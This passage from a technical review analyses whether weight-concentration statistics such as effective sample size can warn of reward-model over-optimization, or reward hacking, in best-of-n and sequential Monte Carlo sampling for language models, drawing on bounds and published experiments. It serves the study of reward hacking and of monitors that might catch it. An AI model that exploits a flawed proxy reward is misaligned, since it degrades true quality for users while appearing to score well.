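Some weights do not build up in this way. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) multiply each weight by the new estimate of a partial text's promise divided by the previous estimate, so the intermediate estimates cancel. If the sampler draws tokens from the language model, concentration depends on how much the current estimates differ and need not grow with length. Drawing tokens from another distribution adds a correction factor at every step, and these factors do not cancel.

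### Resampling and lost ancestors

Resampling hides the collapse because it gives all the redrawn particles equal weights, which returns the ESS to its maximum. But many of the particles are copies, and Xefteri and colleagues note that the particles' shared history makes the sample less diverse.

*Keep the Lineages Alive* (Ahmadi, Azizi et al., 2026) calculates how much ancestry resampling destroys by chance alone. If 16 replacements are drawn independently from 16 equally weighted particles, each original has a (15/16)¹⁶, or 36 percent, chance of never being drawn, so on average 10.3 originals survive. The ESS is 16 both before and after. For large numbers of particles, the surviving share approaches 63 percent.

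Repeated resampling compounds the loss of diversity. Two resampled particles share a parent with probability 1/ESS. If 16 particles are resampled eight times, each time at an ESS of 8, and the weights are independent of ancestry, the chance that two final particles descend from different starting particles is (7/8)⁸, or 34 percent.

Ahmadi and colleagues counted how many starting particles in the self-rewarding sampler still had descendants at the end. On GSM8K, the average was 5.2 out of 16 with the diffusion model LLaDA-1.5 and 1.1 with another, Dream-7B. Each resampling left an average of 9.1 to 11.7 particles without offspring, depending on the model and benchmark. With equal weights, chance alone would leave an average of 5.7 without offspring.

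The original study of that sampler reported a final ESS between 2.65 and 3.52 with four particles and cited this as a sign of reasonable diversity. Its highest value, with LLaDA-1.5, was on MATH, a set of competition problems. When Ahmadi and colleagues ran the same model on MATH-500, a subset of those problems, only 2.7 of 16 lineages survived, the fewest for that model on any of their four benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the particle counts differ, but a high final ESS doesn't guarantee many surviving lineages.

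Other resampling methods change the readings too. Systematic resampling, which spaces its draws evenly, keeps every particle when the weights are equal. Chopthin leaves the weights unequal but limits the ratio of the largest to the smallest. In a four-particle illustration by Ahmadi and colleagues, independent redrawing leaves two lineages and an ESS of 4, while Chopthin leaves three lineages and an ESS of 3.3, so a monitor based on ESS alone would rank the population with fewer lineages higher.

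Their full method also raises very small weights before computing the ESS. With 16 particles, every weight ends up at least a sixteenth of the largest, so the ESS can't fall below about 3.5. An alarm set at an ESS fraction of 0.2, which is an ESS of 3.2, could therefore never go off.

### Why half the particles is a common threshold

Many samplers resample when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. Li and colleagues give this as an example setting, and both studies by Ahmadi and colleagues use it. The threshold is a compromise, because a sampler that resamples too rarely wastes computation extending particles with almost no weight, while one that resamples too often discards partial texts that might have turned out well. Neither consideration involves the true reward, so crossing the threshold is a routine part of sampling.

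With normally distributed log weights, the ESS falls to half the sample size when their standard deviation is about 0.83, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 0.35 since the last resampling. Using the same ESS threshold as a safety limit for best-of-n would allow at most three candidates. That limit would exclude the best accuracy in the table for the invented case with trick answers, which was 95 percent at four candidates.

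A sampler that checks the ESS after every step resamples as soon as it drops below half the number of particles, so the minimum ESS in the log is usually just under half unless a single step causes a large drop. The number of steps between resamplings is more informative than this minimum, because it falls when the weights become uneven faster.

### The baseline for each method

The ESS fraction changes by factors, so it makes sense to subtract the baseline on a logarithmic scale:

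$$\text{excess concentration} = \log\frac{\text{expected ESS fraction}}{\text{observed ESS fraction}}$$

An excess of zero means that the settings account for the whole reading.

| Method | Expected ESS fraction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | (2n−1)/n² | n, with corrections for pool size and ties |
| Soft best-of-n | exp(−β²σ²), or (2n−1)/n² if that is larger | The spread of scores for each prompt |
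| Rejection sampling with exponential weights | exp(−β²σ²) | The spread over all proposals, including rejected ones |
| SMC with independent increments | exp(−kσ²) | Steps since the last resampling and the spread of log increments |

For best-of-n without ties, the excess is always zero apart from sampling error. In soft best-of-n, the larger of the two values is a lower bound on the ESS fraction of the exact weights, which can be somewhat higher.

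With exponential weights, the excess can be informative because real scores are not exactly normal. Suppose 99 percent of scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1 percent all lie five points above the mean of the rest. At β = 1, normal scores with the same overall spread would give an ESS fraction of 0.29, but the actual fraction is 0.043, an excess of 1.9. The high-scoring outputs may again be either exploits or rare correct answers.

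These formulas describe the limit of unlimited samples, so simulating the baseline is safer for small batches. One can draw many batches of N normal scores with the measured spread, compute the ESS fraction of each, and compare the real batch's ESS fraction with the results. If prompts differ in spread, each needs its own simulation.

SMC needs a second baseline, for ancestry. If particles are redrawn independently and their weights are unrelated to their ancestry, the expected share of particle pairs that descend from different starting particles is the product of 1 − 1/ESS over all resampling steps, with ESS recorded just before each step. When the observed share is lower, some lineages as a whole have received higher weights, as one would expect if a reward model consistently scores one line of reasoning higher from early on, right or wrong.

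## What a concentration reading can and cannot show about true reward

The ESS fraction and the proxy's average error under the reference policy together bound the proxy's average error after selection. Without information about the proxy's error, no threshold on the ESS fraction can distinguish an accurate reward model from an exploited one. A few lines of algebra prove both claims.

### The error bound

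Let e(y) be the proxy reward of an output minus its true reward, so a positive e means that the proxy overstates quality. An average over selected outputs equals a weighted average over reference outputs, so the mean error after selection is the reference average of w·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[e]\right| = \left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w\,e]\right| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^2]} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\text{ESS fraction}}}$$

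Here ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy, and the factor in front of it is the square root of the coverage coefficient. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the mean error after selection is at most 0.2 at an ESS fraction of 0.25 and at most 0.5 at a fraction of 0.04. At 0.01 the limit is 1, the full range of the reward, so it rules nothing out. The ESS fraction therefore measures how much damage the proxy's errors could do if they were distributed in the worst possible way.

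The bound also counts errors that do no harm, such as a constant added to every score. Subtracting the average error first gives an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{selected}}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e] = \rho \cdot \sqrt{C - 1} \cdot \mathrm{sd}(e)$$

C is the coverage coefficient, sd(e) is the standard deviation of the error under the reference policy, and ρ is the correlation between weight and error. The weights determine only the factor containing C. Labels on ordinary reference outputs can give an estimate of sd(e). The correlation is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the proxy overstates the reward of the outputs it favors, and most of those are rare under the reference policy.

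Because ρ is at most 1, we can get a guarantee without knowing its exact value. Suppose the proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and sd(e) is 0.1. Best-of-n raises the mean proxy reward from 1/2 to n/(n+1), while the mean error can grow by at most 0.1·(n−1)/√(2n−1). The gain is larger than this limit for every n from 2 to 47, so in that range best-of-n can't have a lower mean true reward than a single draw. The mean true reward could still peak at n = 10 and lose most of its gain by n = 47.

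Wahi derives a similar limit from the KL divergence. If all errors lie in an interval of width M, the mean error changes by at most M·√(KL/2). For best-of-16, this limit is 0.96·M, while the ESS limit is 2.7 standard deviations of the error. The ESS limit is therefore tighter when the standard deviation is below about 36 percent of M, which is likely if most errors are small and a few are large.

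Huang and colleagues show by construction that the ESS bound is tight for any proxy and any set of weights. Applied here, the construction sets the true reward to the proxy reward minus ε(w−1)/√(C−1), which gives a root-mean-square error of ε and a correlation of 1 between weight and error. Changing the minus to a plus gives a correlation of −1, so the proxy understates the true reward of the outputs that selection upweights. The true gain from selection can therefore lie anywhere within ε√(C−1) of the proxy gain, even with the same weights and the same root-mean-square error.

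### How much best-of-n can lose

Huang and colleagues turn the error bound into a guarantee for best-of-n. They measure *regret*, the expected true reward of some good comparison policy minus that of the selected output. The comparison policy has a coverage coefficient of its own, C*, which is large when the reference policy rarely produces what the comparison policy returns. For example, if 5 percent of reference answers are correct, a policy that returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, has a C* of 20. Their bound, up to a constant factor, is

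$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; R_{\max}\,\frac{C^{*}\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

where R_max is the largest possible reward, and n must be at least a constant times C* log(R_max/ε). The first term is the cost of drawing too few candidates to find a good answer. The second is the error bound with n in place of the coverage coefficient, which is valid because best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely. (Without ties the coefficient is close to n/2, so the exact value would make this term about 1.4 times smaller.)

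As n grows, one term falls and the other rises. The n that balances them grows like (C*/ε)^(2/3), apart from logarithms and R_max, and the regret at that point shrinks only like ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues also prove that, up to logarithmic factors, for any n above a constant there is a problem in which best-of-n has regret of order √n·ε, and for every n there is one in which it has regret of order ε^(2/3). Their lower bound for selection methods in general is smaller. Every algorithm has some problem in which its regret is at least a quarter of √C*·ε, and one of their algorithms matches this rate. The difference matters most for accurate proxies. At ε = 0.001, for example, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε.

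Best-of-n does better when the comparison policy's largest weight, C∞, is not much larger than C*. With about C∞·log(R_max/ε) candidates, its regret is of order √C∞·ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues note that C∞ and C* are equal in tasks where answers are either right or wrong. In the example with 5 percent correct answers, every correct answer has a weight of 20 under the comparison policy, so both coefficients equal 20. When the coefficients are equal, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

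One of their lower bounds uses an example with only three possible answers. Suppose half of the reference outputs are right, with a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.9. One in 128 is overrated, with a true reward of 0.2 and a proxy reward of 1. The rest have zero for both. The root-mean-square error is then 0.1. Best-of-8 has an expected true reward of 0.95, but best-of-64 has only 0.68, because 39 percent of the time the 64 candidates include at least one overrated answer, which is then selected. The ESS fraction falls from 0.45 with 8 candidates to 0.048 with 64. At 64 candidates, the error bound is 0.45 and the actual mean error is 0.26.

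To choose n from these theorems, one needs ε and C*, and both depend on the true reward.

### Why no threshold can separate good proxies from bad ones

A sampler computes weights from proxy rewards and, in some methods, the probabilities of the texts, but not from the true reward. For a given reference policy and proxy, the true reward could equal the proxy, or it could fall as the proxy rises, so that every increase in selection does harm. The sampler draws the same outputs with the same probabilities in both cases and gives them the same weights. ESS, entropy, the largest weight and their trends over time therefore have the same distribution in both cases.

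An alarm based on these statistics is just as likely to go off in the first case as in the second, so if it catches 90 percent of the harmful runs, it also stops 90 percent of the beneficial ones. More statistics or a larger sample won't help as long as the alarm uses only the scores and weights.

A low ESS fraction could still be statistical evidence of exploitation if the reward models people train tend to produce a few outlying scores when exploited and smoother scores when accurate. The strength of that evidence would depend on how many times more often a low ESS fraction occurs with exploited proxies than with accurate ones. Estimating this ratio requires labels from comparable prompts and reward models. In best-of-n without ties, the weights depend only on n, so the ratio is always 1 and the ESS fraction provides no evidence of exploitation.

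The relation can also run the wrong way. Wahi describes five possible outputs with two proxies for the same true reward. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, which have reference probabilities of 3.5 and 0.5 percent. Proxy B gives 0.9 to a worthless output that the reference policy produces half of the time. The average true reward under the reference policy is 0.31. With Wahi's probabilities and rewards, best-of-4 raises it to 0.62 under proxy A and lowers it to 0.05 under proxy B. The ESS fraction is 0.46 for A and 0.56 for B, so the harmful selection has the less concentrated weights. (With many more candidates, A also fails, and its true reward approaches 0.1.)

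The error bound holds in this example, but only because it includes ε. The root-mean-square error is 0.13 for proxy A and 0.64 for proxy B. With four candidates, the bound on the mean error is 0.19 for A and 0.85 for B. The actual mean errors are 0.02 and 0.84.

### A rare group with two possible true rewards

Exponential weights do respond to outlying scores, so they give the alarm its best chance. Suppose that for 999 in 1,000 outputs the proxy equals the true reward, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining one in 1,000 has a proxy reward of 6 and a true reward of −5. With p = 0.001 and selection strength β, the ESS fraction is

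$$\frac{\left[(1-p)\,e^{\beta^2/2} + p\,e^{6\beta}\right]^2}{(1-p)\,e^{2\beta^2} + p\,e^{12\beta}}$$

The rare group's share of the selected outputs is p·e^(6β) divided by the expression in square brackets. The ordinary outputs that remain have a mean true reward of β. The last column below changes only the rare group's true reward, from −5 to 6.

| β | ESS fraction | ESS fraction without the rare group | Rare group's share after selection | Mean true reward if the group is worth −5 | Mean true reward if it is worth 6 |
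|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.0% | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 3.0% | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 8.1% | 0.33 | 1.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.37 | 20% | −0.18 | 1.98 |

If the group has a true reward of −5, mean true reward peaks at a β of about 0.62, and an alarm set at an ESS fraction of 0.5 would go off slightly earlier, just below 0.58. That is nearly ideal, but we can tell the threshold is good only because we already know where the peak is. If the group has a true reward of 6, the alarm goes off at the same β. Stopping there gives a mean true reward of about 0.7, while continuing to β = 1 would have given 1.98.

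The error bound is almost exact at β = 1 in the harmful version. The rare outputs have an error of 11 and the others have none, so ε is 0.35 and the bound is 2.21, while the actual mean error is 2.16. The bound is this close because the rare outputs have most of the squared weight and all of the error. In the beneficial version, ε and the bound are both zero.

These figures assume unlimited samples. About 90 percent of batches of 100 outputs contain none of the rare group, and their ESS fraction at β = 1 is usually around 0.4. If a batch contains exactly one rare output, the fraction drops to about 0.02. A batch without the group cannot return a rare output, so the missing alarm does no harm for that prompt. With soft best-of-n on batches of 100, the group's share of the returned outputs is about 7 percent rather than 20. But the alarm gives no advance warning, because the group's absence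 from one batch is almost no help in predicting whether it will appear in the next.

Estimating ε from labels has the same problem. Someone who checks 100 reference outputs against the true reward will usually find no errors, and so will estimate both ε and the bound as zero, just when the sampled weights look safest. With 1,000 labeled outputs, the chance of finding no errors is still 37 percent.

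### Independent error, heavy tails and dependence

How harmful strong selection is depends partly on how the errors are distributed. In the simplest model, the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normal with mean zero. If their variances are τ² and σ², an output with proxy reward u has an expected true reward of

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,u$$

Every increase in the mean proxy reward then brings a proportional increase in the mean true reward. Large errors make selection inefficient but never reverse the gain. When both variances are 1 and the weights are exponential with β = 2, the ESS fraction is about 0.0003, yet the mean true reward is two standard deviations higher than before selection. More generally, if the errors are independent and their density is log-concave (its logarithm never curves upward), a higher proxy reward never means a lower expected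 true reward.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that selecting outputs for high proxy reward can fail to improve true reward when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Their theorem assumes that the error is independent of true reward and has a somewhat stronger form of heavy tail, and that true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the proxy reward threshold for selection rises, the expected true reward of the selected outputs returns to its average under the reference policy, so in the limit selection is no better or worse than a random draw. This happens because very high scores are almost always due to very large errors, which carry no information about quality. If the independent error is sufficiently light-tailed and true reward has no upper limit, they prove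 that expected true reward grows without bound as the threshold rises.

This second result is about the limit, and expected true reward can fall before then. Suppose the true reward is standard normal and the independent error has a standard deviation of 1 for 99 percent of outputs and 10 for the other 1 percent. An output with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected true reward of 1.9. This falls to 0.34 at a proxy reward of 6 and to 0.08 at 8. The error is light-tailed by the formal definition, so the expected true reward rises again at higher proxy rewards, but only by about 0.01 for each additional point.

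Light tails give even less protection when the error depends on the true reward. Kwa and colleagues consider a standard normal true reward where only outputs with true rewards between −1 and 1 have an error, which is normal with mean zero. They state that the expected true reward tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because the outputs with true rewards just below 1 need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. This still supports their point, since the true reward stops growing. If the outputs with errors are instead those with true rewards between −2 and −1, the limit is −1, which is worse than a random draw, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some kind of dependence explains the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed.

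Heavy tails also make the concentration statistics diverge. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the chance that the proxy exceeds x is x⁻³ for x above 1. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1 percent raises the mean proxy reward from 1.5 to 16.5. The KL divergence is only 0.15, so the weight entropy measure, exp(−KL), is 0.86, which suggests a mild change. Yet the ESS fraction is 0.00001, an extreme value. These are population values, however, and a normal sample from the reference policy is very unlikely to contain a one-in-a-billion output.

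### Whether a tail index rescues the alarm

The identical-weights argument also applies to a tail index, which one might monitor instead of ESS because tail shape matters so much. A tail index of the scores describes the sum of true reward and error, so it doesn't show which of the two produced the extreme values. Kwa and colleagues mention stock trading, where profit itself is heavy-tailed and a trader should take extreme outcomes into account. If the true reward is heavy-tailed and the error is light-tailed, the highest scores are the most trustworthy.

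The index also depends on choices unrelated to quality. Taking logarithms of positive scores can turn a heavy tail into a light one, but best-of-n still returns the same output. With exponential weights, the index depends on the selection strength β. If the chance of a score above x falls like e^(−λx), the chance of a weight above z falls like z^(−λ/β), and the Pareto tail index is k = β/λ. Raising β to 0.7·λ therefore brings k to the usual warning level of 0.7, even if the proxy has no error.

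Measurements on real reward models are not very encouraging either. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and the Hill estimator, an older method of estimating a tail index, did not settle on a value as it should for a heavy tail. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the OpenAssistant scores again looked normal, while the Starling results were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the mean score by only about 0.02.

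They read this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, but warn that the errors are probably not independent of quality. Huang and colleagues also used an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, and saw best-of-n lose accuracy on GSM8K with it. The comparison is loose, because random tokens are very different from attempted solutions to math problems. Still, it fits the theory that a proxy with light-tailed scores can be over-optimized. The example with three answers showed that this can also happen with a bounded score.

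### Four outcomes on one path of weights

For best-of-n, the true reward affects the result only through its average at each proxy rank u, the share of reference outputs that score lower. Khalaf and colleagues use this to analyze the four possible curves, which they call monotonic improvement, reward hacking, immediate decline and reward grokking (a decline followed by recovery). Simple choices of true reward produce all four:

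| n | ESS fraction | True reward u | 1 for ranks 0.5 to 0.98, else 0 | True reward 1 − u | 0 for ranks 0.5 to 0.98, else 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| 256 | 0.0078 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.99 |

The ESS fraction is the same in all four cases. An alarm at 0.1 would come too late in the second case and much too late in the third. In the fourth case, it would stop selection during the recovery.

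Khalaf and colleagues classify the curves by the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy ranks. The slope at the top determines whether the curve eventually rises or falls, since with enough candidates only the very top of the ranking matters. But the slope at the bottom does not determine whether the curve rises at first, because going from one candidate to two changes the weights across the whole ranking. For example, suppose the true reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest 1 percent of ranks and then falls steadily to 0. Their rule predicts an initial improvement, but best-of-2 has a lower average true reward than a single draw (0.34 compared with 0.50).

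They also state a theorem that would make over-optimization much easier to handle. For best-of-n and similar methods, with any bounded, non-negative true reward, the expected true reward supposedly either moves in one direction or has a single turning point, so any peak would be the only one.

The theorem is false as stated. Let the true reward be 1 for ranks between 0.5 and 0.9 and for ranks above 0.999, and 0 elsewhere. Most fairly high-scoring outputs are then good, most of the top tenth are exploits, and the top 0.1 percent are good again. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

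$$0.9^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n$$

The curve rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 around n = 45, and then climbs to 0.63 at n = 1,000 and 0.95 at n = 3,000. Smoothing the jumps slightly would not remove these two turning points.

The proof misapplies a variation-diminishing theorem. Under such a theorem, when a fixed function of u is averaged with weights like n·u^(n−1), the average changes sign at most as often as the function does. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the true reward multiplied by 1/n + log u, the factor that appears in the derivative with respect to n. This product changes sign at most once for each n, but it isn't a fixed function because it depends on n. The sign change occurs at rank 0.37 for n = 1, at 0.90 for n = 10 and at 0.999 for n = 1,000.

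A weaker version does hold. If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u and is smooth, integration by parts gives the slope of the best-of-n curve as

$$\frac{d}{dn}\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,(-\log u)\,u^{n}\,du$$

The factor multiplying uⁿ no longer depends on n, and because −log u is positive, this factor changes sign exactly as often as r′ does. By the variation-diminishing theorem, the best-of-n curve can turn at most as often as the true reward turns along the proxy ranking. If the true reward rises with rank and then falls, the curve either has a single peak or does not turn at all.

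Checking that condition requires labels across the whole ranking, including the very top. In the counterexample, 1,000 labeled outputs would include, on average, one from the top 0.1 percent. A test up to 64 candidates would show a clear peak at three candidates and very little recovery afterward. The ESS fractions would be the same as in the four cases above.

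## Testing the alarm on best-of-n and rejection sampling

No published study of best-of-n appears to have tested ESS directly as a predictor of over-optimization. However, several studies report how true reward changes with n, and without ties n alone determines the ESS fraction, so their results show that a fixed threshold would not have worked. In some settings true reward falls with the first extra candidates, while in others it does not fall even with 256 candidates or far more.

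### Designing the test

The test starts with a pool of answers to each prompt, where every answer has a proxy reward and a true reward. We then use the rank-based selection shares to estimate the expected true reward of best-of-n for every n up to the pool size. Gao and colleagues used this kind of estimator. Because all the estimates come from the same answers, much of their sampling noise cancels when we compare different values of n.

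Labeling the whole pool of 512 answers to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions takes about 675,000 labels, which is easy with an answer key but impractical with human raters. Labeling only one answer per question greatly reduces the work but makes the estimates far too noisy at large n. When Schweisthal and colleagues did this with 3,973 questions, simple reweighting gave 95 percent confidence intervals 63 to 74 percentage points wide at n = 256.

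The location of the peak needs an error estimate too. One way is to resample the prompts with replacement many times, recompute the whole curve each time, and record where it peaks. If the peak is at n = 4 in half of the resamples and at n = 32 in the other half, the experiment hasn't located it. The highest of several noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so part of the measured fall after the peak may be an artifact. Choosing the peak on half the prompts and measuring the fall on the other half avoids this bias.

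The true reward on a single prompt is too erratic to test the alarm. Gao and colleagues list the selected answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, the selected answer is a sponge, with a true reward of 0.48. With 100 it is a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000 it is a pothole (0.55). The proxy reward never falls as the number of candidates grows.

Before looking at the test curves, the tester should fix the statistic, the threshold and how far true reward must fall to count as over-optimization, such as one point of accuracy. Each setting (a language model, a reward model and a task) then gives one result. If true reward falls, the lead time is the number of doublings of n between the alarm and the peak in true reward, so an alarm at n = 8 comes two doublings before a peak at n = 32. If the alarm hasn't gone off by the peak, it counts as a miss.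 If it goes off in a setting where true reward never falls within the tested range, it counts as a false alarm.

An alarm that always goes off at n = 2 would score well on these counts alone, so the tester should also record how much true reward stopping at the alarm loses. Results from only a few settings are weak evidence. If an alarm catches three falls out of three, the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate is still 63 percent.

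Finally, the alarm needs to be compared with a baseline that uses only n, such as "stop at 16 candidates". Without ties, this rule is identical to an alarm set at an ESS fraction of 0.125. An ESS alarm on best-of-n can therefore outperform the baseline only when there are ties or repeated answers.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues measured the curve with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its judgments. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score, measured from its starting value, follows

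$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α is the initial slope, and β describes how quickly further selection reduces the gains. This form, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, still fitted well when the experiment was later run up to n = 60,000.

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). (One of their captions gives this expression as the maximum score, which is actually α²/(4β).) For large n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1 and the ESS fraction is about 2/n, so at the peak

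$$\text{ESS fraction} \approx \frac{2}{e}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}\right)$$

No single threshold is right for every reward model, because the right threshold depends on the ratio α/β. Gao and colleagues found that α and β change with the size of the reward model, as does the KL divergence at the peak. Because of the exponential, even modest shifts in the peak matter. A peak at d = 1.5 corresponds to about 25 candidates and an ESS fraction of 0.08, while a peak at d = 2.5 corresponds to about 1,400 candidates and a fraction of 0.0014.

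One of their results is more favorable to the alarm. With the same reward model, language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A threshold calibrated on the smaller model would have worked for the larger one, though a plain limit on n would have worked too.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with openly available models and up to 12,500 candidates for each of 1,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Without this noise, they found it hard to produce over-optimization with best-of-n, even though the ESS fraction at 12,500 candidates is only 0.00016.

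Groups of five reward models were also trained with the same size and data but different random seeds. Some of the five led to over-optimization and others did not. All five have the same ESS fraction at any given n, so the alarm would have gone off for all of them or none. Validation loss didn't identify the bad ones either, since the reward model with the highest loss did not lead to over-optimization while some with lower losses did.

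Coste and colleagues then combined the five scores in three ways. Taking the average still led to over-optimization when the labels were noisy. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average, led to no over-optimization up to 12,500 candidates. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 75 percent above the average for single reward models. The ESS fraction would not reflect these differences, because combining scores changes the ranking of the answers but not the weight of each rank.

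Khalaf and colleagues used a similar setup, with 44-million-parameter proxy reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without label noise. In some of their curves, the gold score rises and then falls as selection on the proxy gets stronger. When stronger selection lowered the gold score throughout, the best choice was no selection, which means an ESS fraction of 1. They located the peaks using a calibration set of true rewards, not the importance weights.

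### Changing the score while n stays the same

Huang and colleagues had found that best-of-n lost accuracy on GSM8K with an OpenAssistant reward model (OASST). *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) studied the same problem with the language model Llama-3.2-3B and up to 512 candidates, using GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

They also tested a correction. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. A large prediction error marks an answer as unfamiliar, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from the answer's score.

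| Benchmark | Peak accuracy, reward model alone | Accuracy at n = 512, reward model alone | Accuracy at n = 512, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

Without ties, the ESS fraction at n = 512 is 0.0039 in every row, with or without the penalty. On BIG-Bench Hard, selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model, gave 22.1 percent accuracy at the same ESS fraction. An alarm based on concentration therefore can't distinguish 1.7 percent accuracy from 22.1 percent.

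(Yu and colleagues write that accuracy on GSM8K with the penalty kept improving as n grew, but in their table it ends 1.5 points below its peak of 82.6 percent. A gap of this size may come from taking the highest of several noisy values, which is why the test should specify a minimum fall beforehand.)

A reward model's name is also not a reliable guide to when it will fail. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues found that OASST did better than two small Skywork reward models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, and that accuracy eventually fell with all three. Schweisthal and colleagues used the same language model with a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, which did far better than OASST.

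### Robots with a faulty simulator

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies best-of-n to a simulated robot. The robot's policy proposes n short sequences of movements, a second simulator predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted score. It chooses again after five control steps. Khattar and colleagues tested three versions of the second simulator, each with a deliberate error. One added random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters to the predicted object positions. In the other two, the simulator's robot arm responded too weakly or too strongly.

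The experiment covered 60 tasks, with ten episodes per task for each setting. Averaged over the three simulator errors, going from 1 to 75 candidates raised the share of episodes completed safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. With an accurate simulator, the share rose to 49.8 percent. The errors therefore removed about half of the possible gain but did not cause a net loss.

Some tasks got worse as n increased. Handing over a soda can with noisy position predictions succeeded in 50 percent of episodes at n = 5 and in 10 percent at n = 75. In a group of tasks that test safety around people, run with the over-responsive simulator, safe completion fell from 82 percent at n = 30 to 70 percent at n = 75. But Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, and the samples are small. The soda can task succeeded in five of ten episodes at n = 5 and one of ten at n = 75. A difference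 at least this large would arise by chance about 14 percent of the time in a two-sided exact test. The drop from 82 to 70 percent, with 50 episodes at each n, is about 1.4 standard errors.

The evidence for proxy exploitation is better. For the noisy simulator, Khattar and colleagues reused the same saved decisions and candidates at every n, and chose the best-scoring action among those predicted to be safe. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75. The ESS fraction of a single decision falls from 0.36 to 0.026 over the same range. Here concentration and exploitation increase together, but the larger n still gave slightly better results on average.

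The robot experiment also shows why an ESS fraction needs a stated unit, such as a single decision or a whole episode. An episode has up to 200 control steps, with up to 40 selections. With all 40 selections and no tied scores, the ESS fraction for the episode is the single-decision value raised to the 40th power, or about 10⁻¹⁸ with 5 candidates and 10⁻⁶³ with 75. A threshold based on single text answers would be meaningless on that scale.

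### Six combinations at the same concentration

Schweisthal and colleagues come closest to a direct test because they report ESS and accuracy for the same experiment. They combined three language models with two reward models, OASST and the larger Skywork model. They computed the accuracy changes from 512 stored answers to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. As discussed earlier, the ESS at n = 256 was roughly 25 out of 3,973, and this single figure covers both reward models.

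The table shows how accuracy at n = 256 differs from that of a single draw, in percentage points.

| Language model | OASST | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

At nearly the same ESS, results range from a gain of almost 24 points to a loss of 1.5 points. Replacing OASST with Skywork improves the result by 19.5 points for Gemma, 16.4 for Llama and 4.6 for Qwen.

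The change at n = 256 doesn't show where each curve peaks. With OASST and Qwen, the best n was 1, so all the selection tested did harm. For the other two language models, Gemma and Llama, one of the tested methods for choosing n gave average gains of 4.8 and 0.3 points respectively, both better than n = 256. The tested values of n were powers of two, so these two curves must peak between 2 and 128 candidates. With Skywork, none of the tested methods for choosing n did better on average than using n = 256.

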